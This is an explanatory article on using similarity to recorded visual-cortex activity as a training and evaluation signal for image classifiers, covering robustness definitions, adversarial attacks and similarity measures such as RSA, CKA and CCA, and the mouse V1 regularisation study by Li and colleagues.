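# Similarity to biological vision as a training and evaluation signal for neural networks

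## Visual cortex, image classifiers and robustness

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "chair" or "dog". Most modern classifiers are artificial neural networks, which turn the picture into intermediate numbers, called activations, before producing a label. Brains also turn pictures into intermediate activity, and neuroscientists can record some of it from the visual cortex, the part of the brain's surface that handles sight. Neural similarity is how well a network's activations agree, under a stated measure, with the activity recorded from an animal shown the same pictures.

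Researchers first used neural similarity to judge networks as models of the brain, and some now use it in training too. *Learning from brains how to regularize machines* (2019) reports that a classifier trained to respond more like mouse cortex was more robust to noisy and deliberately altered images.

### Convolutional networks

Most of these networks are convolutional networks, which process an image in layers. In the first layer, a small grid of weights called a filter slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the results. These sums form a feature map, with large values wherever the image contains the pattern the filter detects, such as an edge at a certain angle. Each filter produces one feature map. The network then sets negative values to zero and usually shrinks each map by max-pooling, which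 keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

The next layer applies its own filters to these maps instead of to the pixels, so its units respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Fully connected layers follow after several rounds of this. Each of their units takes input from every unit in the previous layer, and the last layer gives one score per category. To set the weights, the trainer feeds in labelled images, computes a loss (a number that grows as the answers get worse), and uses the gradient of the loss to shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

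This design draws heavily on neuroscience. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, traces it to Hubel and Wiesel, who found simple and complex cells in the visual cortex of cats in the mid-twentieth century. Simple cells fire for a bar of light at one place and angle. Complex cells respond to the same bar at several nearby places, probably because each one pools the output of several simple cells. Filtering roughly copies what simple cells do, and max-pooling what complex cells do. Convolutional networks became popular in 2012, when the eight-layer AlexNet far outperformed its rivals on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs used in a challenge to sort images into a thousand categories. Deeper designs such as VGG and ResNet followed.

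### The visual areas and how researchers record from them

In primates, object recognition depends on the ventral stream, a chain of cortical areas that runs from V1 (primary visual cortex) through V2 and V4 to inferior temporal cortex (IT). Neurons in V1 behave much like edge detectors, but responses are very different by the later areas. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from V4 and IT in two macaques and trained simple linear classifiers to name the object in a picture from the recorded activity alone. When the objects kept a fixed position, size and orientation, V4 activity was enough to match human accuracy. When these varied, accuracy from V4 dropped quickly, while accuracy from IT still matched human accuracy. IT responses therefore represent an object's identity in a form that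 a simple classifier can read even when the view changes.

The macaque data came from electrode arrays in the cortex, which record the electrical spikes that neurons fire. The arrays time spikes precisely enough that Yamins and colleagues could count those fired between 70 and 170 milliseconds after each picture appeared. But they covered only 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4, and one site can mix the spikes of several neighbouring neurons. Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, isolated 40 single neurons in each area from recordings on this scale.

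Two-photon calcium imaging records from more cells. The neurons carry an indicator that glows more brightly when the cell fires and calcium enters it, and a laser microscope films the glow. *Characterisation of nonlinear receptive fields of visual neurons by convolutional neural network* uses the responses of 2,465 mouse V1 neurons, filmed in four planes, to between 200 and 2,200 natural images. The method's drawback is that fluorescence follows the spikes slowly and indirectly.

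Researchers usually measure human brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which needs no surgery and tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Each voxel averages over tens of thousands of neurons, and a wide variety of models can fit fMRI data equally well, according to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways neuroscience might make AI safer.

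Neurons also respond differently to repeated showings of the same picture, so researchers usually average the responses. Cadieu and colleagues averaged each site over 47 showings of each of 1,960 images, but had only six showings per image for their single neurons. Each repeat takes time that could go to a new picture, and Mineault and colleagues put the limit of a single session with Neuropixels, the probes behind most of the largest electrode recordings, at three to four hours. They estimate that the number of neurons recorded simultaneously doubles about every 5.2 years for electrodes and every 1.6 years for imaging, but the signal-to-noise ratio varies widely between imaging set-ups.

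Researchers in this field tend to use imaging in mice, electrodes in monkeys and fMRI in people. A difference between mouse and human results can therefore come from the measurement method as easily as from the brain.

### What robustness means

A classifier is robust if it keeps giving the right answer when the image changes in ways that should not matter. Whether it counts as robust depends largely on which changes are considered.

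Random noise adds an independent random amount to every pixel. Common corruptions are ordinary image damage, such as blur, noise or fog, that isn't tailored to a particular network. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test, ImageNet-C, which applies such damage to ImageNet pictures. An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen to make the classifier fail.

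Lindsay reports that noise, blur and occlusion usually hurt convolutional networks more than humans, and that training on one type of noise does not carry over to others. The gap is wider for adversarial images. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that an attacker can often reduce a network's accuracy from superhuman to the level of random guessing, although they note that people also appear vulnerable to some adversarial images when they have very little time to look.

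Calling a network "more robust" means little without specifying the kind of perturbation, because success on one test does not guarantee success on another. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) notes that a network can be robust to random noise but still vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence attackers had already bypassed still gave substantial protection against common perturbations.

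There is a reason to care about the worst case even where no attacker exists. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion: a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, whereas a deliberate search may find it. They write one common definition of adversarial robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

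Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, *f* the classifier, *L* the loss, *D* a measure of distance between images and ε the budget, the largest change the attacker may make. For each image, one finds the altered version within the budget that has the highest loss, then averages these losses over all images. Computing the inner maximum exactly is usually infeasible, so experimenters run the best attacks they have and report the network's accuracy under them. A weak attack therefore makes a network look more robust than it is.

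### The size of a perturbation

The distance *D* is usually one of two norms. The L2 norm squares the change in each pixel, adds up the squares and takes the square root. The L-infinity norm is simply the largest change in any one pixel. Take an image of four pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

| | Pixel values | L2 size of change | L-infinity size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
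| Original | 0.50, 0.20, 0.80, 0.40 | – | – |
| Every pixel shifts by 0.1 | 0.60, 0.10, 0.90, 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| One pixel shifts by 0.2 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.80, 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The two altered images are equally far from the original under L2, but an L-infinity budget of 0.15 would allow the first and forbid the second. The difference between the norms is much larger in real images. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) used an L-infinity budget of 4/255, or four steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every colour value by that full amount gives a perturbation with an L2 size of about 6.1. A budget is therefore meaningful only when its norm is stated, because the same number describes quite different attacks under different norms.

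### Attacks and defences

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network and all its weights, and can therefore compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The gradient shows which way to change each pixel to increase the loss, and how sensitive the loss is to that pixel. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a widely used white-box attack, repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss and, if the image then exceeds the perturbation budget, moves it back within the budget. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no gradients. They can submit images to the network and adjust them based on its outputs, or craft adversarial images for another network that may also fool the target. Carlini and colleagues argue that resistance to a true white-box attack implies resistance to black-box attacks, but that the reverse does not hold.

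Adversarial training attacks the current network at each step, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the attacked images correctly. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026), which proposes a defence partly modelled on human vision, still treats adversarial training as the state of the art.

Gradient masking makes a defence look more successful than it is, because the network's gradients no longer lead to its adversarial images even though those images still exist. The telltale sign, according to Goodfellow's *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), is that gradient-based attacks fail while black-box attacks succeed. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), masking is one of the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and later breaks, so a robustness claim that rests on a single gradient-based attack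 deserves some suspicion.

### From predicting the brain to copying it

The idea that image classifiers might connect to neural recordings goes back largely to a 2014 study by Yamins and colleagues. They measured how well each of thousands of candidate convolutional networks sorted 5,760 images into eight categories, and how well it predicted neural responses in inferior temporal (IT) cortex. To predict the responses, they fitted a weighted sum of the network's outputs to each recording site on some of the images, then tested the prediction on held-out images.

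The two scores were positively correlated, at 0.55 among networks with randomly drawn designs and 0.78 among networks that the researchers had optimised for categorisation, even though that optimisation used no neural data. They then built a stronger four-layer network. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance (the part that is not trial-to-trial noise) in IT responses, nearly double the best earlier model, and the layer below it predicted 51.7% in V4. A hypothetical model with perfect knowledge of every category label predicted IT responses distinctly less well than the network did, so category information alone did not account for the match.

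If better classifiers are more brain-like, making a classifier more brain-like might also improve it. Yamins and colleagues argue that a model that predicted IT perfectly would have to recognise objects well, because IT does. The same applies to robustness, to the extent that the robustness of primate vision lies in IT. But a network that captures half of the explainable variance is far from perfect prediction, and whatever makes primate vision robust could be in the other half. The data from Yamins and colleagues also gave an early reason for doubt. Networks optimised for categorisation predicted IT as well as networks optimised directly to predict IT, but the latter were worse at categorisation.

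### The interest from AI safety

AI safety researchers care about the converse question because adversarial weakness has been so hard to fix. Mineault and colleagues call adversarial robustness an unsolved safety problem that extends beyond image classifiers to language models and game-playing systems. By their account, as of 2024, the most robust networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of tiny images, had taken about as much computation to train as GPT-3.5 and were still less robust than people. Reaching human level on ImageNet the same way would take several orders of magnitude more computation than GPT-4. Humans are robust without such training, and adversarial images are defined by reference to what humans would see, so it seems natural to look to biological vision for a remedy.

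They are more skeptical of the evidence than that motivation might suggest. Several groups had reported gains in robustness from neural data, but most had compared their networks with undefended ones instead of adversarially trained ones. Nobody had a theory of why recordings of responses to clean images, which contain no adversarial examples, would make networks more robust.

To test whether the idea could work in principle, Mineault and colleagues ran a simulation with a robust network standing in for the brain. They trained a small "teacher" network adversarially on synthetic data, then trained "student" networks either on its labels alone or on its labels plus the similarity structure of its internal activity on clean inputs. With the smallest training set, accuracy under attack was 45% for students trained only on labels and 62% for those that also matched the teacher's activity. Adversarial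 training without matching reached 68%, and combining the two added at most one point. In a second version using CIFAR-10 images, the benefit of matching shrank and eventually vanished as they added noise to the teacher's activations.

One system can evidently gain robustness from another's responses to clean images alone. But in this case the teacher was an artificial network built to be robust, and the experimenters could read its activity without noise and in any quantity, none of which is true of real cortex. Mineault and colleagues conclude that the direct path from neural data to robust networks is "rather narrow", and see more hope in learning how the brain forms robust representations and using that to design new algorithms.

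Experiments are thus needed to determine whether similarity to visual cortex makes a network more robust, and they have to rule out simpler explanations for any gain. Even a real gain would not show that the network and the brain work in the same way, because two systems can respond alike to the same pictures by different means. Cadieu and colleagues found that the best networks of 2014 rivalled IT on their object recognition task, but they left open whether those networks relied on similar computational mechanisms.

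## How similarity between a network and neural recordings is measured

An experimenter shows the same images to an animal and to a network and records the responses in two tables of numbers, each with one row per image. Table *X* has a column for each recorded neuron, and table *Y* has a column for each unit in one layer of the network. A measure of neural similarity computes a score from the two tables.

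A network and an animal can be shown the same images, but no rule pairs a given neuron with a given unit, and a layer may have thousands of units when the electrodes recorded only a hundred neurons. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) addressed this mismatch in *Representational Similarity Analysis*. Their method (RSA) measures how similar the responses to different images are within each system, then compares those similarities between the systems. Linear predictivity and canonical correlation analysis instead fit a map between units and neurons. Each of these measures discards some information, and a high score is hard to interpret without knowing what was discarded.

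### Similarity matrices

Take two neurons that respond (4, 0) to image A, (3, 1) to image B and (2, 5) to image C, with the first neuron's response written first. Li, Brendel and colleagues, in *Learning from brains how to regularize machines*, build the similarity matrix by averaging the responses over all images, which here gives (3, 2), and subtracting that average from each response. This leaves (1, −2) for A, (0, −1) for B and (−1, 3) for C. They then take the cosine of the angle between each pair of centred responses:

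$$S_{ij}=\frac{(r_i-\bar r)\cdot(r_j-\bar r)}{\lVert r_i-\bar r\rVert\,\lVert r_j-\bar r\rVert}$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the list of responses to image *i* and *r̄* is the average response. For A and B, the dot product is 1 × 0 + (−2) × (−1) = 2 and the lengths are √5 and 1, so the cosine is 0.89. The same calculation gives −0.99 for A and C, and −0.95 for B and C. Images A and B shift the two neurons' responses away from the average in nearly the same direction, and C shifts them in nearly the opposite direction.

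Firing rates are never negative, so without centring, all the images would seem somewhat similar merely because they all make neurons fire. The three cosines would be 0.95, 0.37 and 0.65.

A cosine does not depend on length, so the matrix does not show that C moves the neurons about three times as far from their average as B does. Swapping the two neurons, or rotating all the centred responses together, also leaves every cosine the same, so the matrix does not depend on which neuron does what. This makes it possible to compare a mouse with a network, and to pool data from different mice, which have different neurons but see the same images. Li and colleagues averaged the matrices from eight recording sessions into one target.

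RSA compares the neural matrix with the network's matrix, usually by correlating their entries. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) uses matrices of dissimilarities (typically one minus a correlation) and recommends correlating their ranks instead of their values, since fMRI in particular may distort the distances between responses non-linearly. Even the type of rank correlation can change the result. In a simulation where the true model was known, Kendall's τ_A ranked it first, but Spearman's correlation ranked two cruder models, based on image categories, above it. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) uses the ordinary Pearson correlation, so RSA scores from different papers are not always comparable.

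The word "centred" can also be misleading. Many RSA studies correlate the responses to two images across neurons, which subtracts each image's average over neurons instead of each neuron's average over images. In the example, this would give correlations of 1, −1 and −1, because a correlation over two neurons can only be 1 or −1.

### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares images with images, but it uses plain dot products instead of cosines. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing one network with another. After centring every column, one computes the matrix *XX*ᵀ, which holds the dot product of the neural responses for every pair of images, and the matching matrix *YY*ᵀ for the network. One multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by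 the size of each matrix:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle \mathrm{vec}(XX^{T}),\mathrm{vec}(YY^{T})\rangle}{\lVert XX^{T}\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^{T}\rVert_F}=\frac{\lVert Y^{T}X\rVert_F^{2}}{\lVert X^{T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{T}Y\rVert_F}$$

The symbol ‖·‖_F means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. The numerator is, up to a constant, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, an older measure of statistical dependence. The division makes the score independent of the overall scale of the activations (*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, 2024).

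Dot products give more weight to images that evoke strong responses. In the example, they are 2 for A and B, −7 for A and C, and −3 for B and C, so a network that reproduces the value for A and C will score well almost regardless of how it responds to B.

CKA gives even more weight to the main directions of variation. Statisticians split a population's responses into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much of the variance they carry. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, worked out what happens to CKA when random noise of equal variance replaces one component, *k*, in a copy of the data:

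$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i^{2}}{\sum_i\lambda_i^{2}}$$

Each λ is the variance of one component. If two components have 90% and 10% of the variance, destroying the smaller one lowers CKA only to 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. Normalised Bures similarity, a related measure that does not square the variances, falls to 0.90. The angular Procrustes score, also related, finds the rotation that best aligns one set of responses with the other and measures the remaining angle; it falls to about 0.71. The same damage can therefore look negligible or serious, depending on the measure.

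### Linear predictivity and canonical correlation

Linear predictivity is the score Yamins and colleagues used in 2014: how well a weighted sum of the network's units predicts each neuron on held-out images. Brain-Score, the first large public platform for ranking networks against brain recordings, used it too. Most researchers now fit the weights *W* by ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights:

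$$W^{*}=\arg\min_{W}\ \lVert X-YW\rVert_F^{2}+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_F^{2}$$

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The score is then either the share of variance explained, *R*², or a correlation. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) correlates predicted with measured responses on held-out data for each recorded dimension of the brain, then averages the correlations.

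Linear predictivity measures how well a network's units predict the recorded neurons, and predicting the units from the neurons would generally give a different score. A network can score well even if most of its units have no counterpart among the neurons, because the fit can give those units a weight of zero.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) reweights both sides. It looks for one weighted sum of neurons and one weighted sum of units that correlate as strongly as possible over the images:

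$$\rho_1=\max_{a,b}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xa,\,Yb)$$

CCA then finds a second pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, then a third, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations or of their squares. It ignores how much variance each sum carries, so a faint pattern shared by a few neurons can count as much as the dominant one.

Deep CCA allows for curved relationships too. Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs*, pass the recordings through one small neural network and the classifier's activations through another, and apply CCA to the outputs. They train everything together to minimise

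$$L_{\mathrm{DCCA}}=-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\rho_i\big(f_x(X),\,f_y(Y)\big)$$

where *f*ₓ and *f*_y are the small networks and *C* is the number of correlated pairs, ten in their experiments. Their reason for adding the small networks is that the brain's code may relate to the classifier's in a way no weighted sum can express. But the more a measure can transform, the less it can distinguish. Kornblith and colleagues make this point with mutual information, which no reversible transformation can change. In a network whose layers are all reversible, the mutual information between any two layers is the same, so it can't tell them apart.

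### Stretching one axis

Three small networks show how far the measures can disagree. The first copies the two neurons exactly. The second is the same except that its first unit's responses are multiplied by four, so it responds (16, 0), (12, 1) and (8, 5) to A, B and C. The third is unlike the neurons, with one unit responding only to B and the other only to C.

| Network's responses to A, B, C | Cosine AB | Cosine AC | Cosine BC | RSA (Pearson) | CKA | *R*² of linear fit, and CCA |
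|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy: (4, 0), (3, 1), (2, 5) | 0.89 | −0.99 | −0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stretched copy: (16, 0), (12, 1), (8, 5) | 0.45 | −0.98 | −0.60 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Unlike the neurons: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.80 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1 |

The stretch halves the cosine between A and B, but an ordinary linear fit compensates by dividing the weight on the first unit by four. Its predictions therefore stay the same for every image, including images not used in the fit.

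The perfect fit in the last row has a different cause. Centred responses to three images vary in only two dimensions, so any two units that aren't copies of each other can reproduce any two neurons perfectly. Kornblith and colleagues prove a general version of this. Once a layer has at least as many independent units as there are images, every measure that is unaffected by invertible linear maps of that layer gives it the same score, regardless of what the layer computes. Convolutional layers are often that wide. The usual remedy is to test on held-out images, because the perfect fit would most likely fail on a fourth image.

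Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should not ignore stretching. The relative size of directions seems to carry information, because networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar large components, and gradient descent learns faster along some directions than others. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* adds that batch normalisation, a common network operation, is an invertible linear map but still changes a network's behaviour.

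They also trained ten convolutional networks that differed only in their starting weights, then used each measure to match every layer of one network to the corresponding layer of another. CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and CCA 1.4% or 10.6% depending on how they averaged it. They repeated the test on transformers, another type of network, using layers that all had the same width. There, every measure did reasonably well and CKA had little or no advantage. This is decent evidence that CKA suits comparisons between convolutional networks, but the test included no neural recordings, which are small, noisy samples of cells.

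### Whether matching similarities is the tighter constraint

Li and colleagues trained their classifier to match similarity matrices rather than to predict the mouse neurons through a linear readout. They argue that this is a tighter constraint because a readout can compensate for a wide range of changes in the network, so the network could predict the neurons perfectly while its own similarities looked quite different from the brain's.

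If *M* is any invertible matrix, the activations *YM* with the readout *M*⁻¹*W* give exactly the same predictions as *Y* with *W*. The cosines, however, generally stay the same only if *M* is a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with uniform scaling. Every network therefore belongs to a large family, including the stretched copy in the table, whose members have equal predictivity but different similarity matrices.

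Matching the cosines doesn't guarantee a good linear readout, because cosines discard length. Suppose one neuron's centred responses to four images are 3, 1, −2 and −2, and one unit's are 2, 2, −1 and −3. In one dimension a cosine can only be 1 or −1, and the signs of the responses agree, so the similarity matrices are identical. Yet the best linear readout explains only 79% of the neuron's variance. Matching dot products instead would guarantee a perfect linear readout, because if *XX*ᵀ equals *YY*ᵀ, one set of responses is a rotation of the other.

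Cloos and colleagues tested a related question by adjusting artificial data until it reached two chosen similarity scores at once against recordings from monkey frontal cortex. An angular Procrustes score of 0.9 guaranteed a score at least that high under ordinary linear regression, but data with a regression score of 0.9 could have a wide range of Procrustes scores. This is the asymmetry Li and colleagues describe, though for a measure they did not use. It disappeared when Cloos and colleagues used ridge regression tested on held-out conditions, and the two scores could then vary independently.

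The ridge penalty is probably part of the reason, because it discourages large weights, which weakly active units need in order to contribute to the prediction. Suppose a neuron responds 1, 0 and −1 to the three images after centring, and a unit does exactly the same. With a penalty of 2, the fitted weight is 0.5 instead of 1, so the prediction is half the size of the neuron's response. If the unit's activity is multiplied by four, the prediction reaches 94% of the response. Stretching therefore does affect linear predictivity as researchers now compute it, though less when they tune the penalty, as Höfling and colleagues do by trying 19 values from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁹.

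The strictness of similarity matching also depends on the summary measure. The stretched copy still scores 0.97 under RSA and 0.96 under CKA, and it would score 1 under a rank correlation because the three cosines stay in the same order. The loss that Li and colleagues used penalises each pair of images separately, so it would penalise a drop in cosine from 0.89 to 0.45.

Matching similarity matrices constrains a network more tightly than fitting a linear readout, but the tighter constraint may not be better. Pirlot and colleagues object that it forces a whole layer to resemble whichever neurons the electrodes happened to reach, which in the monkey data they discuss were roughly a hundred cells covering only part of the visual field. A readout would leave the rest of the layer free. They also object that cosines can't capture strongly non-linear relationships, and that unreliable neurons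 can drown out reliable ones. Some of these objections apply less to the mouse experiment, because each session recorded about 8,000 cells and Li and colleagues gave unreliable neurons less weight. Their argument for matching similarity matrices succeeds against an unpenalised linear readout, but it does not establish that the extra constraints are the useful ones.

### Noise ceilings and unreliable neurons

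Because responses vary between showings of the same image, even a perfect model can't predict them exactly. The noise ceiling is the best score such a model could reach on the data. Call the variance of a neuron's average response across images σ², and the variance across repeated showings of the same image η². If the experimenter averages over *T* showings and the noise is independent each time, the highest possible *R*² is

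$$R^{2}_{\max}=\frac{\sigma^{2}}{\sigma^{2}+\eta^{2}/T}$$

With σ² = 1 and η² = 3, the ceiling is 0.25 for single showings and 0.77 for averages over ten. A network that explains 20% of the single-showing variance therefore explains 80% of the variance that any model could explain.

For RSA, Nili and colleagues estimate the ceiling as a range. The upper end is the average correlation between each subject's matrix and the mean matrix of all subjects, which is slightly too high because the mean includes the subject being compared. The lower end compares each subject with the mean of the others, which is slightly too low because the data are limited. Researchers need a better model if the best one falls short of this range, and better recordings if it reaches a ceiling far below 1.

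Höfling and colleagues also use other people's brains as the reference. In fMRI data from ten people watching short videos, they predicted each person's responses from the average of the other nine and from other individuals. A network can score above these references because another person's scan is noisy and a network's activations are not. Under linear predictivity, the best networks matched or beat them. For this reason, Nili and colleagues warn against formal comparisons between noiseless models and noisy brain data.

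One can also correct the score itself. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, split the neurons of each animal, and the units of each network, into two halves. They divide the typical correlation between the two systems by the typical correlation between halves of the same system:

$$\rho_{\mathrm{corrected}}=\frac{r_{\mathrm{cross}}}{r_{\mathrm{self}}}$$

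If two halves of the neurons in the same system correlate at 0.5 and the two systems correlate at 0.4, the corrected correlation is 0.8. The correction assumes that the noise is independent between halves. It also treats any real difference between the halves as noise.

Li and colleagues deal with noise before they compute any similarity. They showed 100 of their images ten times each and used the repeats to give every neuron *a* a weight

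$$w_a=\frac{\sigma_a}{\eta_a}$$

by which they multiply its responses. A neuron that reacts differently each time to the same picture then contributes little. This stretches the neural axes in just the way that linear predictivity ignores and cosines do not. Halving the second neuron's weight in the three-image example changes the cosines from 0.89, −0.99 and −0.95 to 0.71, −0.98 and −0.83. The target is therefore partly a choice the experimenters make about which neurons to trust.

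The weights don't remove the noise. Similarities computed from single showings of the images had a correlation of only 0.39 with similarities averaged over repeats. Averaging reduces the random variation, but noise also lengthens each response vector in a random direction, which pulls the cosines towards zero, and averaging the cosines doesn't correct this. Li and colleagues therefore computed their target from a response model, a network trained to predict the neurons' responses. The averaged similarities varied much less between sessions and mice than between repeats of the same image, so the matrix seems to reflect mouse visual cortex in general more than the particular cells recorded.

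### Held-out images, held-out animals and the choice of layer

Researchers must test a fitted readout on new images, as the third network in the table shows. Similarity matrices need no fitting when researchers use them only to report a score, which Nili and colleagues count as an advantage. But a network trained on a similarity matrix must also be tested on held-out images. The data must be split by image rather than by pair. 5,000 images make about 12.5 million pairs, so both images in a held-out pair could easily have appeared in other pairs during training.

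Generalising to new animals is harder. A readout fitted to one monkey's neurons can't be applied to another's, so researchers must fit new weights. Only the network's features and perhaps the choice of layer carry over. With a similarity matrix, they can compare the network directly with an animal whose data weren't used in the target. With both methods, the number of animals limits the conclusion. The toolbox by Nili and colleagues requires at least 12 subjects to treat them as a sample of a wider population, whereas monkey studies often have two or three.

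A network has many layers, and researchers must decide which to compare with a given brain area. Pirlot and colleagues fixed the choice in advance. Their classifier, CORnet-Z, has four stages named after V1, V2, V4 and IT, and they matched its V1 stage to V1 recordings. Höfling and colleagues scored up to 15 layers, used the training videos to choose the best layer for each brain area, and reported that layer's score on the test videos. Choosing on the test videos would have inflated the result, because the highest of 15 noisy scores tends to be high partly by chance. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* finds the best of 22 layers for each brain region, then checks whether regions further from V1 match deeper layers.

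Li and colleagues let training decide. They computed the similarities at five layers of an 18-layer network and combined them with adjustable weights:

$$S^{\mathrm{CNN}}_{ij}=\sum_k \gamma_k\,S^{(k)}_{ij},\qquad \gamma_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_k\gamma_k=1$$

All five weights started at 0.2, and in most runs one grew to nearly 1 while the others fell to nearly 0. The layer with the largest weight was usually layer 5, but with some settings it was layer 1 or layer 9, depending on the random starting point. Li and colleagues suspect that the weight grows for whichever layer is easiest to adjust during training. If so, a large weight is poor evidence that a layer corresponds to mouse V1.

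### When the score becomes the training goal

Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained only to name objects also predicted responses in inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Their score was informative because the networks had not been trained to raise it. If a neural regulariser raises the same score, the increase shows mainly that the training worked. The score may also have risen without the network becoming much more similar to the brain overall, for example if the network matches only the few components that dominate the measure. A second measure that was not used in training is a more useful check.

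Cloos and colleagues tested how easily a high similarity score can be reached. They took five sets of recordings from monkeys, including two from visual areas, and for each one created a table of random numbers of the same size. They adjusted the numbers by gradient descent to make them more similar to the recordings. At each stage, they trained a simple classifier to read task information from the table, such as the kind of object on the screen or the rule the monkey was following.

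Artificial data could score close to 1 for similarity to neural recordings while carrying less information about the monkey's task than the real neurons did. This happened with recordings from the frontal eye field, an area involved in directing gaze, under CKA, unpenalised linear regression and, at some penalty strengths, ridge regression with held-out conditions. There was also no general threshold for a good score. The score at which artificial data carried 90% of the task information in one set of frontal recordings was below 0.5 under one measure and almost 1 under another. Under angular Procrustes, it was just over 0.5 for that dataset but more than 0.8 for the frontal eye field recordings.

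Large components explain much of this. As CKA rose, the artificial data captured the largest component first and many of the smaller ones only near the maximum score. Some of the task information was in those smaller components. When Cloos and colleagues replaced the recordings with random data whose components had the same variances, the components were captured at nearly the same scores. The order therefore depends on how the variance is distributed and hardly at all on what the neurons encode.

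This matters for neural regularisers because Li and colleagues describe their loss as close to CKA when similarities are not near −1 or 1. A classifier trained with such a loss could match the broad layout of the neural responses and miss finer structure, including whatever helps an animal cope with altered images. But its classification loss also rewards it for keeping the information it needs to name objects. The tables of random numbers had no such second objective, so they show a weakness in the score more than they predict how classifiers will behave. The classification loss does not help with robustness, though, if the training images are all clean.

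## Training a network to match mouse visual cortex

In *Learning from brains how to regularize machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues trained a network to classify small images and, at the same time, to match mouse V1 in how similarly it represented different photographs from a separate set. They then tested whether this training made the network more robust to random noise and adversarial perturbations.

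The researchers expected a network with brain-like responses to be harder to fool with adversarial images, because such an image looks the same to a person as the original and so probably evokes a similar response in the brain. This is plausible but far from certain. The recordings came from mice rather than people, and from V1, where a small change in the pixels might alter the responses even if the animal never notices it. The mice also saw only clean pictures, so the data don't show directly how their neurons respond to altered ones.

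### The recordings

Li and colleagues recorded V1 neurons with two-photon calcium imaging in awake, head-fixed mice that could run on a treadmill. Each scan covered about 8,000 neurons while the mouse viewed 5,100 ImageNet photographs for half a second at a time. They showed 100 of the photographs ten times and the other 5,000 once, for 6,000 presentations. The photographs were 64 by 36 pixels and grayscale, because mice are not sensitive to the colours that matter to people.

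*Learning from brains how to regularize machines* takes its motivation from human vision but uses data from mice. Li and colleagues wanted to record many cells at once, and the genetic tools for that exist in mice. One reviewer remarked that mice are "pretty much blind", and Li and colleagues accept that mice see less well than primates.

The labels of the eight scans used for the target begin with what looks like an animal number. If it is one, four scans came from one mouse, three from a second and one from a third, so the agreement between mice is based on only three animals.

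### From noisy recordings to a target

Most of the photographs appeared only once, and similarities from single showings were very noisy. They had a correlation of 0.39 with the averages over repeats, so the two shared only about 15% of their variance (the correlation squared).

Li and colleagues therefore trained a response model for each scan, a three-layer convolutional network that takes a photograph and predicts every recorded neuron's response using a weighted sum of its last layer's outputs. The network also takes the position and size of the pupil and the mouse's running speed, because these affect V1 activity regardless of what is on the screen. Li and colleagues trained it on the 5,000 photographs shown once and tested it on the 100 repeated ones.

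A model trained on noisy responses can still give clean predictions. The noise in a single showing is unrelated to the photograph, so the model can't predict it for new photographs. Over thousands of photographs the noise largely cancels, and the model mostly learns the part of each response that the photograph determines. The model's similarities correlated at 0.73 with the averages over repeats, explaining about 53% of the variance. The model's similarities also covered a wider range than the measured ones, which noise had pulled towards zero.

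The earlier reliability weight *w*ₐ, a neuron's signal divided by its noise, applies here too. Li and colleagues multiplied it by a further weight *v*ₐ, the correlation between the model's predictions for that neuron and its recorded responses:

$$\hat r_{ai}=w_a\,v_a\,\hat\rho_{ai}$$

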